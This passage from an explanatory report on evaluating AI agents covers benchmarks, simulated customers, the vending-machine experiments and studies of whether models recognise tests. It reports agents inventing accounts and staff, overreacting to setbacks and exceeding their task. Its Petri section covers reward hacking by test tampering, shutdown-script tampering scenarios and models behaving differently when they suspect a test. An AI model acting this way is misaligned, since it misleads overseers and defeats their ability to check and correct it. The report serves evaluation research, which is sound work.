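Partial credit helps developers see where an agent fails, but the rate of full completion is usually more useful for deciding whether to deploy it. If an expense claim has nine correct fields and a wrong amount, someone still has to notice the error and redo the claim.

### Noisy and underspecified requests

In most of these benchmarks, the instructions are accurate and the agent starts with the tools it needs. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) removes some of that help. Some of its 437 tasks involve data files with irrelevant or dirty entries, some require the agent to find an online tool, and some are questions based on faulty memories. In one of these questions, a user tries to identify an anime series but misremembers some of the details.

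Xi and colleagues tested 15 models and ran each task three times. GPT-5 came first with an average of 46.15%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 37.17%. GPT-5 found the right answer at least once in three attempts on 65.68% of the tasks, so many of its failures were on tasks it could sometimes solve.

In the most useful part of the study, the researchers compared the difficult version of selected tasks with an easier version that was identical except that one obstacle had been removed.

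| Obstacle | GPT-5 without it | GPT-5 with it |
|---|---|---|
| Key information hidden in files | 61.67% | 49.60% |
| Agent must find the right tool | 53.57% | 46.78% |
| Misleading details in the request | 48.15% | 40.74% |

Each obstacle lowered the score by about 7 to 12 percentage points. A benchmark with only clean requests would therefore overstate how well this agent handles messy ones. The figures don't show how far a particular company's results would fall, because that depends on how often its users make messy requests.

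AgentGym2 lets agents use the whole internet, so it is not a sealed replica, and a page may change between two runs. It also grades short answers instead of the state of a system. A language model grades the answers, and it agreed with human reviewers on 98.9% of the outputs they checked. This is strong evidence that the grader can recognise a correct answer, but an agent that gives correct answers may still be careless when it changes a customer's records.

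### A network without defenders

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses a simulated company network to measure how far an agent can carry a cyberattack. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking control of it, and the institute counts the steps the agent completes. The count gives more information than a pass or fail, because an agent that stops at step 20 is much closer to a working attack than one that stops at step two.

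The network has no active defenders to investigate alarms, disconnect machines or cancel stolen passwords, so the agent loses nothing by being easy to detect. A successful run shows that an agent can take over a weakly protected network on its own, but not that it could do so while a security team was trying to stop it.

### Finding faults in finished products

A developer with a product to release needs to know what is wrong with it, not where its model ranks. Ahmed, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *SpecOps*, automated this kind of testing. Their system uses several language-model agents to test another agent in four stages:

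1. **Test generation.** One agent writes a scenario, a request and the expected result. A second agent looks for gaps. In an example about replying to an email, it notices that the request mentions sales projections that do not exist and adds them to the setup.
2. **Environment setup.** Another agent creates the necessary files or sends the necessary emails to a test account.
3. **Execution.** A further agent operates the product through its normal interface, with keyboard and mouse, and records the screen.
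4. **Validation.** An investigator checks what changed, and a judge compares the evidence with the expected result. In the email example, the product sent the right figures but signed the message with the placeholder "[your name]".

SpecOps tested five products: three that handle email, one that manages files and one that answers personnel questions. In 99 tests, it correctly reported 164 faults, made 15 false reports and missed 26 faults that human reviewers found in the same runs. About 92% of its reports were correct, and it caught about 86% of the faults that appeared. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 0.89. A test cost about $0.73 and took less than eight minutes.

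The second percentage covers only faults that occurred during the tests, and SpecOps tested each feature of a product once. A fault that occurs in one run out of 20 would usually not appear in a single test, and the researchers would not have counted it as missed.

The division into stages seems to matter. When Ahmed and colleagues gave the whole job to AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent, it submitted the request to the product in only 11.1% of the tests and reported no faults. In one case the product failed to back up some files, and AutoGPT tried to make the backup itself instead of reporting the failure.

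SpecOps runs products in real applications, including Gmail and the Ubuntu operating system, with test accounts and invented data. This avoids the errors of an imitation Gmail but gives the testers less control. For example, they could not change an email's timestamp and had to adapt their scenarios. An agent with a real email account can also write to real people.

### Faulty tasks and graders

Benchmark graders make mistakes, as SpecOps does when it judges a product. The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, published in 2025, separates two questions: whether an agent needs the ability a task is meant to measure in order to pass it, and whether the grader recognises a correct result.

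One of its examples is from τ-bench, where the customer in some airline tasks asks for something that the policy forbids. The correct final database is then identical to the starting one, so an agent that does nothing passes. This fault is worse than one that lowers every score equally, because it favours agents that give up. FDE-Bench's developers guard against the same problem by confirming that trivial strategies fail.

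Later teams have repaired some of τ-bench's tasks, but not all. According to *J-tau* (2026), which introduces a Japanese version, the revised benchmark still contains tasks that no agent can solve and tasks with more than one possible correct outcome. *J-tau* also criticises τ-bench's method of combining scores, which overestimates some models. *ReIn* (2026), a study of how agents recover from errors, reused the benchmark only after filtering out unreliable annotations.

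These errors matter more as agents improve. If 5% of the tasks are impossible, an agent that completes 40% of the set still has plenty of room to improve. An agent that completes 94% may have solved almost all the solvable tasks, and the remaining differences between agents may mostly reflect the grader.

Newer benchmarks build in more checks. For *OSWorld 2.0*, a coding agent wrote tests for each grader, two people completed each task independently, and several advanced agents then attempted it. The researchers looked for both false passes and false failures. For example, if a task is to find the shortest walking route and the grader checks only the places along the way, an agent can pass with a driving route. The researchers repaired or removed such tasks.

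*AutoBuddy* (2026) uses a simulated workplace in which software computes the expected result of each task from the company's records and rules. This should prevent the errors people make when they write hundreds of answers by hand, but a mistake in one rule could make the expected result wrong for every task that depends on it.

### Comparison and prediction

A fixed replica is useful for comparing agents under equal conditions. If two models use the same harness on the same tasks and one succeeds much more often, the difference is probably due to the model. The same method can show whether a new prompt or an extra safeguard helps.

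The conditions being compared have to match down to the harness and individual settings. In TheAgentCompany, GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks with one harness and 4.0% with another. *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) reports that a single setting in τ²-bench, which controls whether the model keeps its most recent reasoning, changed scores by three to five percentage points. The difference in scores must also be large enough to be meaningful. REAL's top two models were less than three percentage points apart, a gap of three tasks out of 112.

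Even in an accurate replica, a benchmark score can differ from the agent's success rate in deployment, because the mix of tasks may differ. Suppose the refund agent handles 95% of simple returns correctly but only 40% of disputed charges. It would score 67.5% on a benchmark with equal numbers of each. In a shop where nine out of ten requests are simple returns and the rest are disputed charges, it would succeed about 89.5% of the time. To correct for this, the shop could weight the results by its own mix of requests, which it would need to know.

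Benchmark designers also remove difficulties to make grading possible. *τ<sup>τ</sup>-Bench* (2026), in which agents build customer-service agents for a simulated client, acknowledges this. Its designers made sure that every policy fact was available somewhere and that the documents agreed with one another. In real projects, clients forget to mention rules or give contradictory ones. Part of the job is to notice these problems, which the benchmark does not test.

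## Simulated users and businesses compared with real ones

The most direct way to check how closely a replica matches reality is to run the same task in both and compare the results. This costs much more than running a benchmark because it requires real people or a real business. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have made this comparison for the simulated customers in τ-bench. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has made it less formally for a whole business, by simulating a vending machine and then installing real ones.

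### People in place of the simulated customer

For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) recruited 451 adults in the United States through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. The participants read the instructions for τ-bench tasks, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, and played the customer in a chat window. The agent (GPT-5.2), its tools and the grader stayed the same, so that only the customer changed.

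Each of three separate groups worked through all 165 tasks, giving 495 conversations. This let the researchers measure how much people differ from one another, which is a fair standard for judging a simulator. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. Developers had fine-tuned four of these models to simulate users or behave more like people.

A GPT-5 judge screened out participants who played the role badly. In a check of 51 conversations, its decisions differed from a human reviewer's on eight, and six of those were acceptable conversations that it had rejected. If the judge tended to reject terse or confused people, the study would understate how much real customers differ from simulated ones.

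### Four differences in behaviour

The simulators differed from people in how they wrote, how much information they gave at once, how they expressed doubt and how they reacted when a conversation went badly.

| Behaviour | People | Simulators |
|---|---|---|
| Messages of three words or fewer | 29.0% | GPT-4o: 1.0% |
| Messages with a polite expression | 15.3% | GPT-4o: 49.0% |
| Identifiers, such as order numbers, per message | 2.6 | UserLM-8B: 4.8 |
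| Messages that express uncertainty | 7.3% | GPT-4o: 14.6%; UserLM-8B: 3.0% |
| Messages that change approach | 8.4% | GPT-4o: 19.1%; CoSER-8B: 16.5% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. The human participant typed only a name and ZIP code, had to try again when the agent could not find the account, and was unsure which order to choose. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the same questions in complete sentences, specified a refund method without being asked, and finished in three turns.

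In another task, the agent opened the wrong flight reservation. The human user twice replied that it was the wrong one, without elaborating. GPT-4o, as the simulated user, apologised, said it did not know which reservation was right, and told the agent to add three bags to a different trip anyway.

The evidence on reactions to errors is the weakest of the four. Zhou and colleagues searched every customer message for certain words and patterns, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake. A customer who writes "instead" may be working around an error or prefer another product.

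### How the User-Sim Index works

The researchers combined their measurements into the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, they compared the simulator's average, *M*, with the human average, *H*:

similarity = 100 × 2 min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*).

The result is 100 when the averages match. For politeness, GPT-4o's average is 49.0% and the human average is 15.3%, so the result is 100 × 30.6 / 64.3, or about 48. Averaging the similarities within each of the four kinds of behaviour gives four scores.

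The index also includes a comparison of outcomes. Zhou and colleagues sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and calculated

ECE = Σ (*n*<sub>b</sub> / *N*) × |*s*<sub>b</sub> − *h*<sub>b</sub>|,

where *n*<sub>b</sub> is the number of tasks in band *b*, *N* is the total number of tasks, and *s*<sub>b</sub> and *h*<sub>b</sub> are the agent's success rates with the simulator and with people. ECE stands for expected calibration error. The bands stop a simulator from looking accurate because it makes easy tasks too hard and hard tasks too easy. Subtracting the ECE from 1 and multiplying by 100 gives the outcome score.

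The remaining score measures how closely the models and people agreed about the agent's quality. People completed a survey after each conversation, and the models rated the same conversations. The researchers put both sets of ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, subtracted the average gap from 1 and multiplied the result by 100.

The index is the average of the six scores. DeepSeek-V3.1 had the highest index, 76.0, with scores of 45.1 for communication style, 86.6 for information, 74.5 for clarification, 87.6 for reactions, 88.1 for outcomes and 74.3 for ratings. Comparing the groups of people with one another gave an index of 92.7.

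More capable models were not necessarily better at simulating customers. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while the much older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7.

Giving all six scores equal weight won't suit every purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an index of only 60.3, largely because it did not write like a person. But its ECE was 0.081, the same as when people were compared with other people, while DeepSeek-V3.1's ECE was 0.119. A developer who wants to estimate a success rate could reasonably choose Claude 3.7 Sonnet over DeepSeek-V3.1, despite its lower index.

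### Higher success rates and kinder ratings

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with one of them. Zhou and colleagues call the simulated version an "easy mode" because the agent seldom has to extract information from an impatient or uncertain customer. The agent did worse with the four fine-tuned simulators than with people. They attribute this to the simulators' difficulty with complicated role-playing instructions rather than to greater realism.

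The size of the gap depends on the simulator and probably on the agent too, so a developer cannot correct for it by subtracting 14 percentage points from every simulated score. Participants talked only to GPT-5.2, so the study did not test whether simulators rank competing agents correctly. The researchers repeated the simulations with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent, and the order of the five simulators they tried stayed much the same, but they had no new human conversations for comparison.

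GPT-5.1 also rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the rating scale for how human-like it seemed and by 18% for overall performance. It was slightly stricter than people about whether the agent had completed the task.

People also disagreed with τ-bench's grader, which checks the final database. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader failed, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those it passed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the grader misses much of what customers care about. Some of the disagreement may instead come from things that customers cannot judge or have no reason to report. For example, a customer who is refunded twice for a €30 return might well be satisfied. A shop therefore needs to check its ledger for such errors as well as ask customers how difficult the agent was to deal with.

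On 50 tasks, the researchers tried to make the GPT-5-mini simulator behave more like a person by instructing it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and push back after errors. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%, but uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%. The index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and the ECE worsened from 0.18 to 0.29. This was one prompt and one model, so a better prompt may exist, but developers would need human conversations to identify it.

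### Other comparisons with people

Zhou and colleagues summarise several related studies. The closest is by Seshadri and colleagues (2026), who ran about 1,440 sessions with about 360 people on τ-bench's shopping tasks and concluded that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people. They also examined demographic differences, which the index does not cover. Naous and colleagues (2025) studied conversations about coding and mathematics and likewise found that better assistants do not make better simulated users.

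The evidence on user profiles is less consistent. *SimulatorArena* (Dou et al., 2025) compared simulated and human users of math and writing assistants. Simulators that had a profile of the user agreed better with human evaluations, though Zhou and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that profiles alone are unreliable. A profile of a particular person gives a simulator different information from a general instruction to be less polite, which may explain their different effects.

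All the participants in the Carnegie Mellon study were acting. Someone pretending to want a refund loses nothing if it never arrives, so they may give up sooner or complain less than a real customer would. The participants also lived in one country, and 89% spoke mainly English. Even so, the study is good evidence that simulated customers make customer-service tests too easy. The researchers recommend using simulators for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the conclusions hold.

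### A simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether an agent can run a simple business for months of simulated time. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day to operate a vending machine. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, sets prices and collects the takings. A second agent handles the simulated physical work, such as filling the machine. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent cannot pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price.

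When the agent emails a wholesaler, GPT-4o writes the reply from information about the real company. Customers never write to the agent, and a formula calculates their purchases from each product's normal sales, reference price and price elasticity (how strongly sales respond to a change in price). If a drink normally sells ten units a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price by 20% would cut sales by 30%, to seven. The program then adjusts for the weather, the day, the season and the variety of products, and adds random variation.

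Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218 over five runs. A person who played for five hours without prior knowledge finished with $844, although one attempt by one person is a weak baseline. Sonnet's results also varied widely, and its worst run ended at $476.

Its shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent believed an order had arrived before it had, so its attempts to stock the machine failed. It then misread the rule about unpaid fees, announced the business had closed and, when the $2 charges continued, tried to contact the FBI. Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between such breakdowns and when the model's memory filled up.

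### The real shop

In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. Employees bought snacks from a refrigerator and wrote to the agent on Slack, a workplace chat service. The customers, goods and payments were real, but the agent's email tool could not send real messages, and Andon Labs played the wholesaler without the agent's knowledge.

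The shop lost money. Anthropic reported that the agent offered metal cubes below cost, gave away products and let customers persuade it to issue discount codes. When an employee pointed out that nearly all of its customers qualified for the staff discount, the agent announced it would end discounts, then resumed them within days. It also ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15 online, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had invented.

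On 31 March, the agent described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee. The next day it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Employees objected, and it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Anthropic could not determine what caused the episode.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, keep customer records, check prices in a web browser and collect payment before ordering. Its instructions also required it to research a new product's price and delivery time before making an offer, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Another agent, which acted as the shop's chief executive, helped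 less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled.

Customers could still manipulate the agents. The agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. One agent also offered an employee a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, with more than 500 users and six language models. Total sales exceeded $14,000, but none of the agents made a meaningful profit, even with regular help from staff. One agent agreed to sell $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 with the credit. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (2026) reports that by June 2026 the project had grown to include AI-run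 stores and cafés.

### Which failures the simulation found

| Failure | Simulated machine | Real shops |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about the business | Treated an undelivered order as delivered | Invented a payment account |
| Escalation after a setback | Tried to contact the FBI about a $2 fee | Described delayed refunds as a "nuclear" crisis |
| Poor management of stock and prices | Ordered more products when it already had some in storage | Almost never raised a price when demand was high |
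| Giving in to customers | Customers could not write to the agent | Free products, repeated discounts and $50,000 of credit |
| Accepting unsupported claims from customers | Customers could not write to the agent | Announced that an employee had won election as chief executive |
| Inventing tools or staff to satisfy a customer | None reported | Described a nonexistent purchasing tool and four imaginary pricing staff |

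Vending-Bench therefore gave a useful warning about agents that lose track of events and then overreact. It could not have exposed the failures that depended on persuasion, because it modeled customers with a formula. Running it more often or estimating demand more accurately would not have changed that.

Simulated customers who can talk would fill part of this gap, but the Carnegie Mellon results suggest that ordinary ones would be too cooperative. A language model playing a polite shopper is unlikely to ask for $50,000 of credit and then insist on paying with it. To test how an agent handles such behavior, developers would have to instruct simulated customers to exploit it, perhaps with tricks that real customers have tried.

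Andon Labs has since revised the simulation using lessons from real deployments, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, Epoch AI's description of the new version. Agents now run the business for a simulated year and face dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and demands for refunds. In a separate version, several agents compete, each with one machine. *AutoVend* (2026) lists newer benchmarks that simulate a supermarket or several online stores, and points out that a final balance is little help in explaining why an agent succeeded or failed. For example, a low balance could come from bad pricing or from generosity to customers, which need different remedies.

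Project Vend is a case study of one business, so it can show that a failure happens but not how often it would happen elsewhere. Its simulation and first real phase used different models and tools, so their profits can't be compared directly. Between the two real phases, Anthropic changed the model, instructions and tools, and employees grew tired of asking for discounts. Any of these could have improved the results. The Andon Labs report is not fully independent evidence, since its seven machines appear to include Anthropic's.

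The customers were also unusual. Andon Labs reports that, on most days, people at every site tried to trick its agents several times, and acknowledges that this may make the tests less realistic. Agents in an ordinary office would probably face fewer attacks, while those on a public website might face more determined ones.

### How teams evaluate deployed agents

Most companies do not run comparisons like these before they deploy an agent. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports what they do instead, based on a survey and a separate set of interviews between April and November 2025.

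The survey drew 306 valid responses, of which 86 concerned agents in production or pilot use. Participants could skip questions, and only 31 answered the one about evaluation methods. Of these, 74% used human review, 52% used a language model as a judge and 42% used rule-based checks. They could choose more than one method, so the 74% may include teams that relied mainly on another method.

The interviews covered 20 deployed systems, 14 in production and six in pilot use. For 15 of them, the team had no benchmark set (a collection of tasks with expected results). These teams relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which compare two versions on different groups of users. The other five teams had built their own sets, four of them from existing material such as logs and support tickets. A team without a benchmark set may still run tests, and the study did not measure how many teams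 had a replica.

Teams had practical reasons for these choices. Some had to spend months collecting and labelling examples. Others built a different version of the agent for each client, so one set of tasks would not fit them all. In insurance, a mistake may go unnoticed until it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's approval.

Many teams reduced the risk by limiting what the agent could do. In the survey, 68% of the 60 teams that answered let the agent take at most ten steps before a person intervened. Interviewed teams described agents that could read data but not change it, and others whose changes had to pass automated checks in a sandbox first.

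The researchers found participants largely through their professional networks and industry events, so neither sample represents all companies. The figures describe 2025, and practices may have changed as agents have become more capable. Still, the figures suggest that much of the evidence about deployed agents comes from their real work, so it is important to collect that evidence safely.

### Shadow running

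In shadow running, the agent receives live requests, but software stops its actions from taking effect. Employees still do the work, and developers compare the agent's decisions with the employees'. If a customer asks the online shop for a refund, the agent can look up the order and prepare a €30 payment, but its payment request goes to a log instead of the payment provider, and an employee issues the actual refund.

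Shadow running captures the current mix of requests in the customers' own words, which no replica can produce by itself. It may show that many customers ask about two orders in one message, or that old orders have missing fields. The shop can also use it to weight benchmark results by the share of simple returns and disputed charges it receives.

The method works best for the first decision in a task, because withholding an action changes what should happen next. As with recorded responses, an agent that requests a refund and then checks the order may find no refund and request it again. Developers could prevent this by returning an invented confirmation, but that adds a small replica to the live test, and the replica can be wrong in the same ways as any other.

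Conversations also diverge because the customer answers the employee, not the agent, so developers never find out how the customer would have responded to the agent's question. Shadow running would not have revealed how readily the vending agents gave discounts after several rounds of pressure, unless an employee happened to have almost the same conversation.

In a related arrangement, the agent's suggestions go to staff. One team interviewed by Pan and colleagues has an agent that writes bug reports for engineers but cannot alter the production system. This protects the system, but the engineers may act on the reports, so the agent still affects the work. In strict shadow running, staff do not see the agent's answer before making their own decision, which keeps the comparison fair.

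Both arrangements carry risk. The agent still reads real records, and 69% of the systems in one part of the survey retrieved confidential or sensitive data. Developers have to protect the logs and make sure that every tool that can change something is covered, including any that send messages.

### Staged release

In a staged release, the agent's actions take effect, but only within limits that the developers widen over time. The shop could start with refunds to its own employees. It could then give the agent 1% of customer requests, with a maximum refund of €50 and a person approving each payment. Later, it could remove the approval for small amounts. Before each stage, the developers can record how many failures they expect, then compare that with how many occur.

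Several teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed release agents internally first, because mistakes do less harm there and someone is nearby to correct them. But employees may not behave like customers. At Anthropic's shop, for example, staff competed to get free products.

Staged release can show how people respond to the agent and how its actions affect the rest of the business. For example, a refund may confuse the accounting department, or customers may learn that repeating a request gets them a better offer. To measure such effects, the shop should assign requests at random to the agent or to the existing process. If employees send the agent only easy cases, it will look better than it is. Results from the approval stage reflect the work of both the agent and the reviewer, so they do not show how the agent would perform alone.

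Small stages often miss rare failures. If the agent pays twice in one of every 1,000 refunds, and the failures are independent, the chance of seeing at least one in *n* refunds is 1 − 0.999<sup>*n*</sup>. That chance is 18% for 200 refunds and reaches 95% at about 3,000. In a replica, the developers can drop the provider's reply on every run and find the same fault in an afternoon, if they think to test for it.

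## Experiments on whether agents can tell a replica from deployment

Evaluation awareness could make the refund agent's test results misleading. Google designed much of Mirror Dimension to keep agents from recognising a test, but good design doesn't prove that a model believed the replica was real. Researchers have therefore tried to measure recognition directly. They have mostly used coding agents, because researchers can compare those tests with their own coding sessions.

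Whether a model recognises a test and how it behaves during the test are separate questions. A model may suspect it is being tested and carry on as usual, or it may behave well for reasons unrelated to suspicion.

### Three measures of recognition

Researchers can count how often a model writes in its reasoning that it may be in a test. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this for the UK AI Security Institute in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, using research tasks that a model could sabotage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason before answering, and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned one, but the researchers could not see its reasoning. These counts are a lower bound on how often models recognise a test, because a model can recognise one without writing that it has. They are also weak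 evidence of how strongly a model believes it is in a test, because the researchers counted passing mentions, after which a model often treated the situation as real.

A second approach is to show a model a finished trajectory and ask whether it came from a test or from deployment. Experimenters need to ask the same question about real deployment trajectories for comparison, because models misjudge those too. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found that Sonnet 4.5 sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

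The realism win rate builds that comparison into the question. A judge model receives one test trajectory and one real trajectory and ranks them by realism. After many such pairs,

*W* = (pairs in which the judge ranks the test trajectory as more realistic) / (all pairs).

Suppose researchers pair a test of the refund agent with each of 25 real sessions, and the judge mistakes the test for the real session in five pairs. The test's win rate is 20%, and the judge has correctly identified it in the other 80% of pairs. A win rate of 50% means parity, because a judge that cannot tell the two apart has to guess and should pick each about half the time.

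Tests are hardest to tell from real sessions when the win rate is 50%. At 90%, the judge separates the two as well as it would at 10%, but swaps the labels. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured a win rate of 66% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and 83% after they revised the tests to look more realistic. The revised tests looked more real than real sessions did, so they were still distinguishable.

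Ahlqvist and colleagues regard the win rate as closer to an upper bound on recognition, since the judge knows that one of the two trajectories is a test and only has to pick it out. The two bounds can differ widely. In one of their experiments with Claude Opus 4.7, more realistic tests cut the score for stated awareness from 19% to under 1%, but the win rate reached only 11%, meaning that the model could still identify the test in 89% of pairs.

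### One audit in Petri

All of these experiments use or build on Petri, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025. Petri uses one language model, the auditor, to test another, the target. In a scenario from Kissane and colleagues, the audit runs as follows:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which is a brief for the auditor. It asks for a coding project with a real bug in the part that writes HTML tables, and a failing test that includes a condition no correct code can meet.
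2. The auditor writes the target's system prompt, defines its tools and sends a message in the role of the user. The message asks the target to fix the code without changing the tests.
3. The target calls a tool to read a file. The file doesn't exist, so the auditor invents its contents and returns them as the tool's result.
4. The target continues to work, and the auditor continues to answer as both the user and the computer. It can also return to an earlier point and try a different message.
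5. A judge model reads the trajectory and decides whether the target tampered with the test instead of reporting the problem. Researchers call such tampering reward hacking.

This kind of replica takes little work to set up because nobody has to build the project. But the auditor has to keep track of every file it has invented, and a project that looks too tidy or has contradictions can show the agent that it is being tested.

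Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added a realism filter, a model that checks each of the auditor's actions and requests a rewrite of any that seem implausible. It also revised the seed instructions by adding specific names and places, removing phrases that implied nobody was watching, and letting opportunities for bad behaviour arise later. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced stated awareness of being tested by a median of 47.3%. The filter alone reduced it by 37.2%, and the revised instructions alone by 21.7%.

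These figures cover only what the targets wrote. The researchers had looked for stated awareness and revised the instructions to try to reduce it, so some improvement on that measure was to be expected. They hoped unstated recognition would fall too but had no firm evidence of how much.

### Real prompts, tools and code

Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor system prompts, tool definitions and codebases from actual deployments, which it could search and then copy or adapt. They ran ten audits for each of five scenarios with an impossible test, using Sonnet 4.5 as auditor, target and judge. The real trajectories came from one researcher's sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

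The average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. In its written reasoning, the judge described the test as "too clean" much less often when the auditor had real material to draw on, which may explain the increase. The judge mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a larger project is harder for the auditor to keep track of.

The collection included codebases that closely matched the scenarios, such as one with a real bug in the plotting library Matplotlib. When Kissane and colleagues supplied less relevant code, the win rate fell only slightly, but the auditor was more likely to ignore the collection and invent a project.

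But real material helped little in tests of sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. The researchers gave the auditor example messages from real people in unusual or vulnerable situations, and the auditor's own messages became barely more convincing. This matches the results from Carnegie Mellon, where telling a simulated customer to act more like a person made it less accurate overall.

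### Cues in the task and cues in the environment

Some tests look suspicious because of their scenario. Kissane and colleagues ran one in which a coding agent can tamper with the shutdown script and learns that a newer model will replace it. Against a mixture of real coding sessions and unusual or harmful conversations, the win rate was near zero even when the auditor had real prompts and code. A more detailed and plausible seed instruction raised it to 15.0%, and adding the real prompts and code raised it only to 19.3%.

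Souly and colleagues distinguish cues in the task, such as a chance for the agent to prevent its own shutdown, from cues in the environment, such as an implausible error message. They separated the two by holding the task constant. They collected trajectories from their own institute's use of Claude Code, summarised the users' requests, and had an auditor stage the same requests in a replica. They reconstructed the replica's system prompt and tools by inspecting Claude Code's network requests.

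On these ordinary tasks, the models could barely distinguish the replica from real use. The best, the pre-release Opus 4.5, identified the replica in 62% of pairs (a win rate of 38%), and most did worse than chance. When the models saw trajectories one at a time, they labelled replica and real ones as tests at similar rates.

The models recognised the same replica much more easily when it contained an opportunity for sabotage. They often gave the high stakes and sensitive subject as their reason, so more realistic files and tools would have solved only part of the problem.

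Task cues may be unavoidable in tests for rare and serious misconduct. Souly and colleagues argue that these cues do less harm if the same tasks also occur in deployment, because the model would be equally suspicious there. Kissane and colleagues found some evidence of this. When their judge compared real trajectories with one another, it tended to rate harmful requests from real users as less realistic than ordinary coding.

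A request to return a €30 item is ordinary for the refund agent, so the developers can concentrate on making the data, tools and error messages realistic. It would be harder to disguise a test in which a manager asks the agent to hide duplicate refunds from an auditor. If the agent refuses, the developers cannot be sure it would refuse a real manager who asked less openly.

### Revising every action of the auditor

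Ahlqvist and colleagues tried to remove both kinds of cue by using more computing power on each of the auditor's actions. In their method, called critique refinement, the auditor drafts its next message or tool result. A copy of the target model explains what makes the draft look like a test, and the auditor revises it. Another copy compares the two versions and keeps the one that looks more like deployment.

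In the main version, four drafts each go through two rounds of revision, and the best version of each competes in a knockout. The actual target receives only the final choice. Each turn of the audit therefore requires 32 calls instead of the usual two: 12 to the auditor, eight for critiques, 11 for comparisons and one to the target.

The researchers ran 149 scenarios on each of four targets. A copy of the target also served as the judge for the win rate. The costs in the table come from a subset of 50 scenarios.

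| Target | Win rate, standard Petri | Win rate, critique refinement | Cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 → $19.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 → $33.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 → $28.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 → $23.90 |

Each audit thus cost 18 to 29 times as much as a standard one. These figures are corrected estimates that assume the software reuses repeated text efficiently. It did not do so in the researchers' own runs, where an audit of Opus 4.8 cost about $79.

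Revising a draft repeatedly raised the win rate more than generating extra drafts did. For Sonnet 4.6, 16 rounds of revision on a single draft raised it from 9% to 34%, while choosing among several unrevised drafts hardly changed it. A critique can point out a specific flaw for the auditor to remove, but a new draft may repeat that flaw.

The researchers also tested whether the money would be better spent on longer audits, by letting the auditor take 235 turns instead of 30 and explore several versions of a conversation. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic version had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same set of comparisons. But the longer audits uncovered more misbehaviour, so they may be the better choice for a developer who thinks the model is unlikely to be behaving well just because it suspects a test.

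### Losing the point of the test

An auditor can most easily make a suspicious test realistic by leaving out the suspicious part. If a shutdown test never includes the shutdown alert, for example, the trajectory looks like ordinary coding but doesn't show how the agent responds to a shutdown. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore had a judge score how faithfully the auditor followed its seed instruction.

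This score fell modestly for three of the four targets, but for GPT-5.5 it fell from 0.88 to 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1. To find the cause, the researchers took ten scenarios prone to this problem and replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. Faithfulness recovered only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. GPT-5.5 mentioned the scenario's specific purpose in about 9% of its critiques, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8, so its advice more often led the auditor away from that purpose.

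The gains in realism persisted when the researchers counted only scenarios in which the auditor followed its instruction about as closely as in a standard audit, so abandoned tests do not fully explain them. But a language model scored how faithfully the auditor followed its instruction, and nobody checked those scores against human ratings.

### Running the real harness

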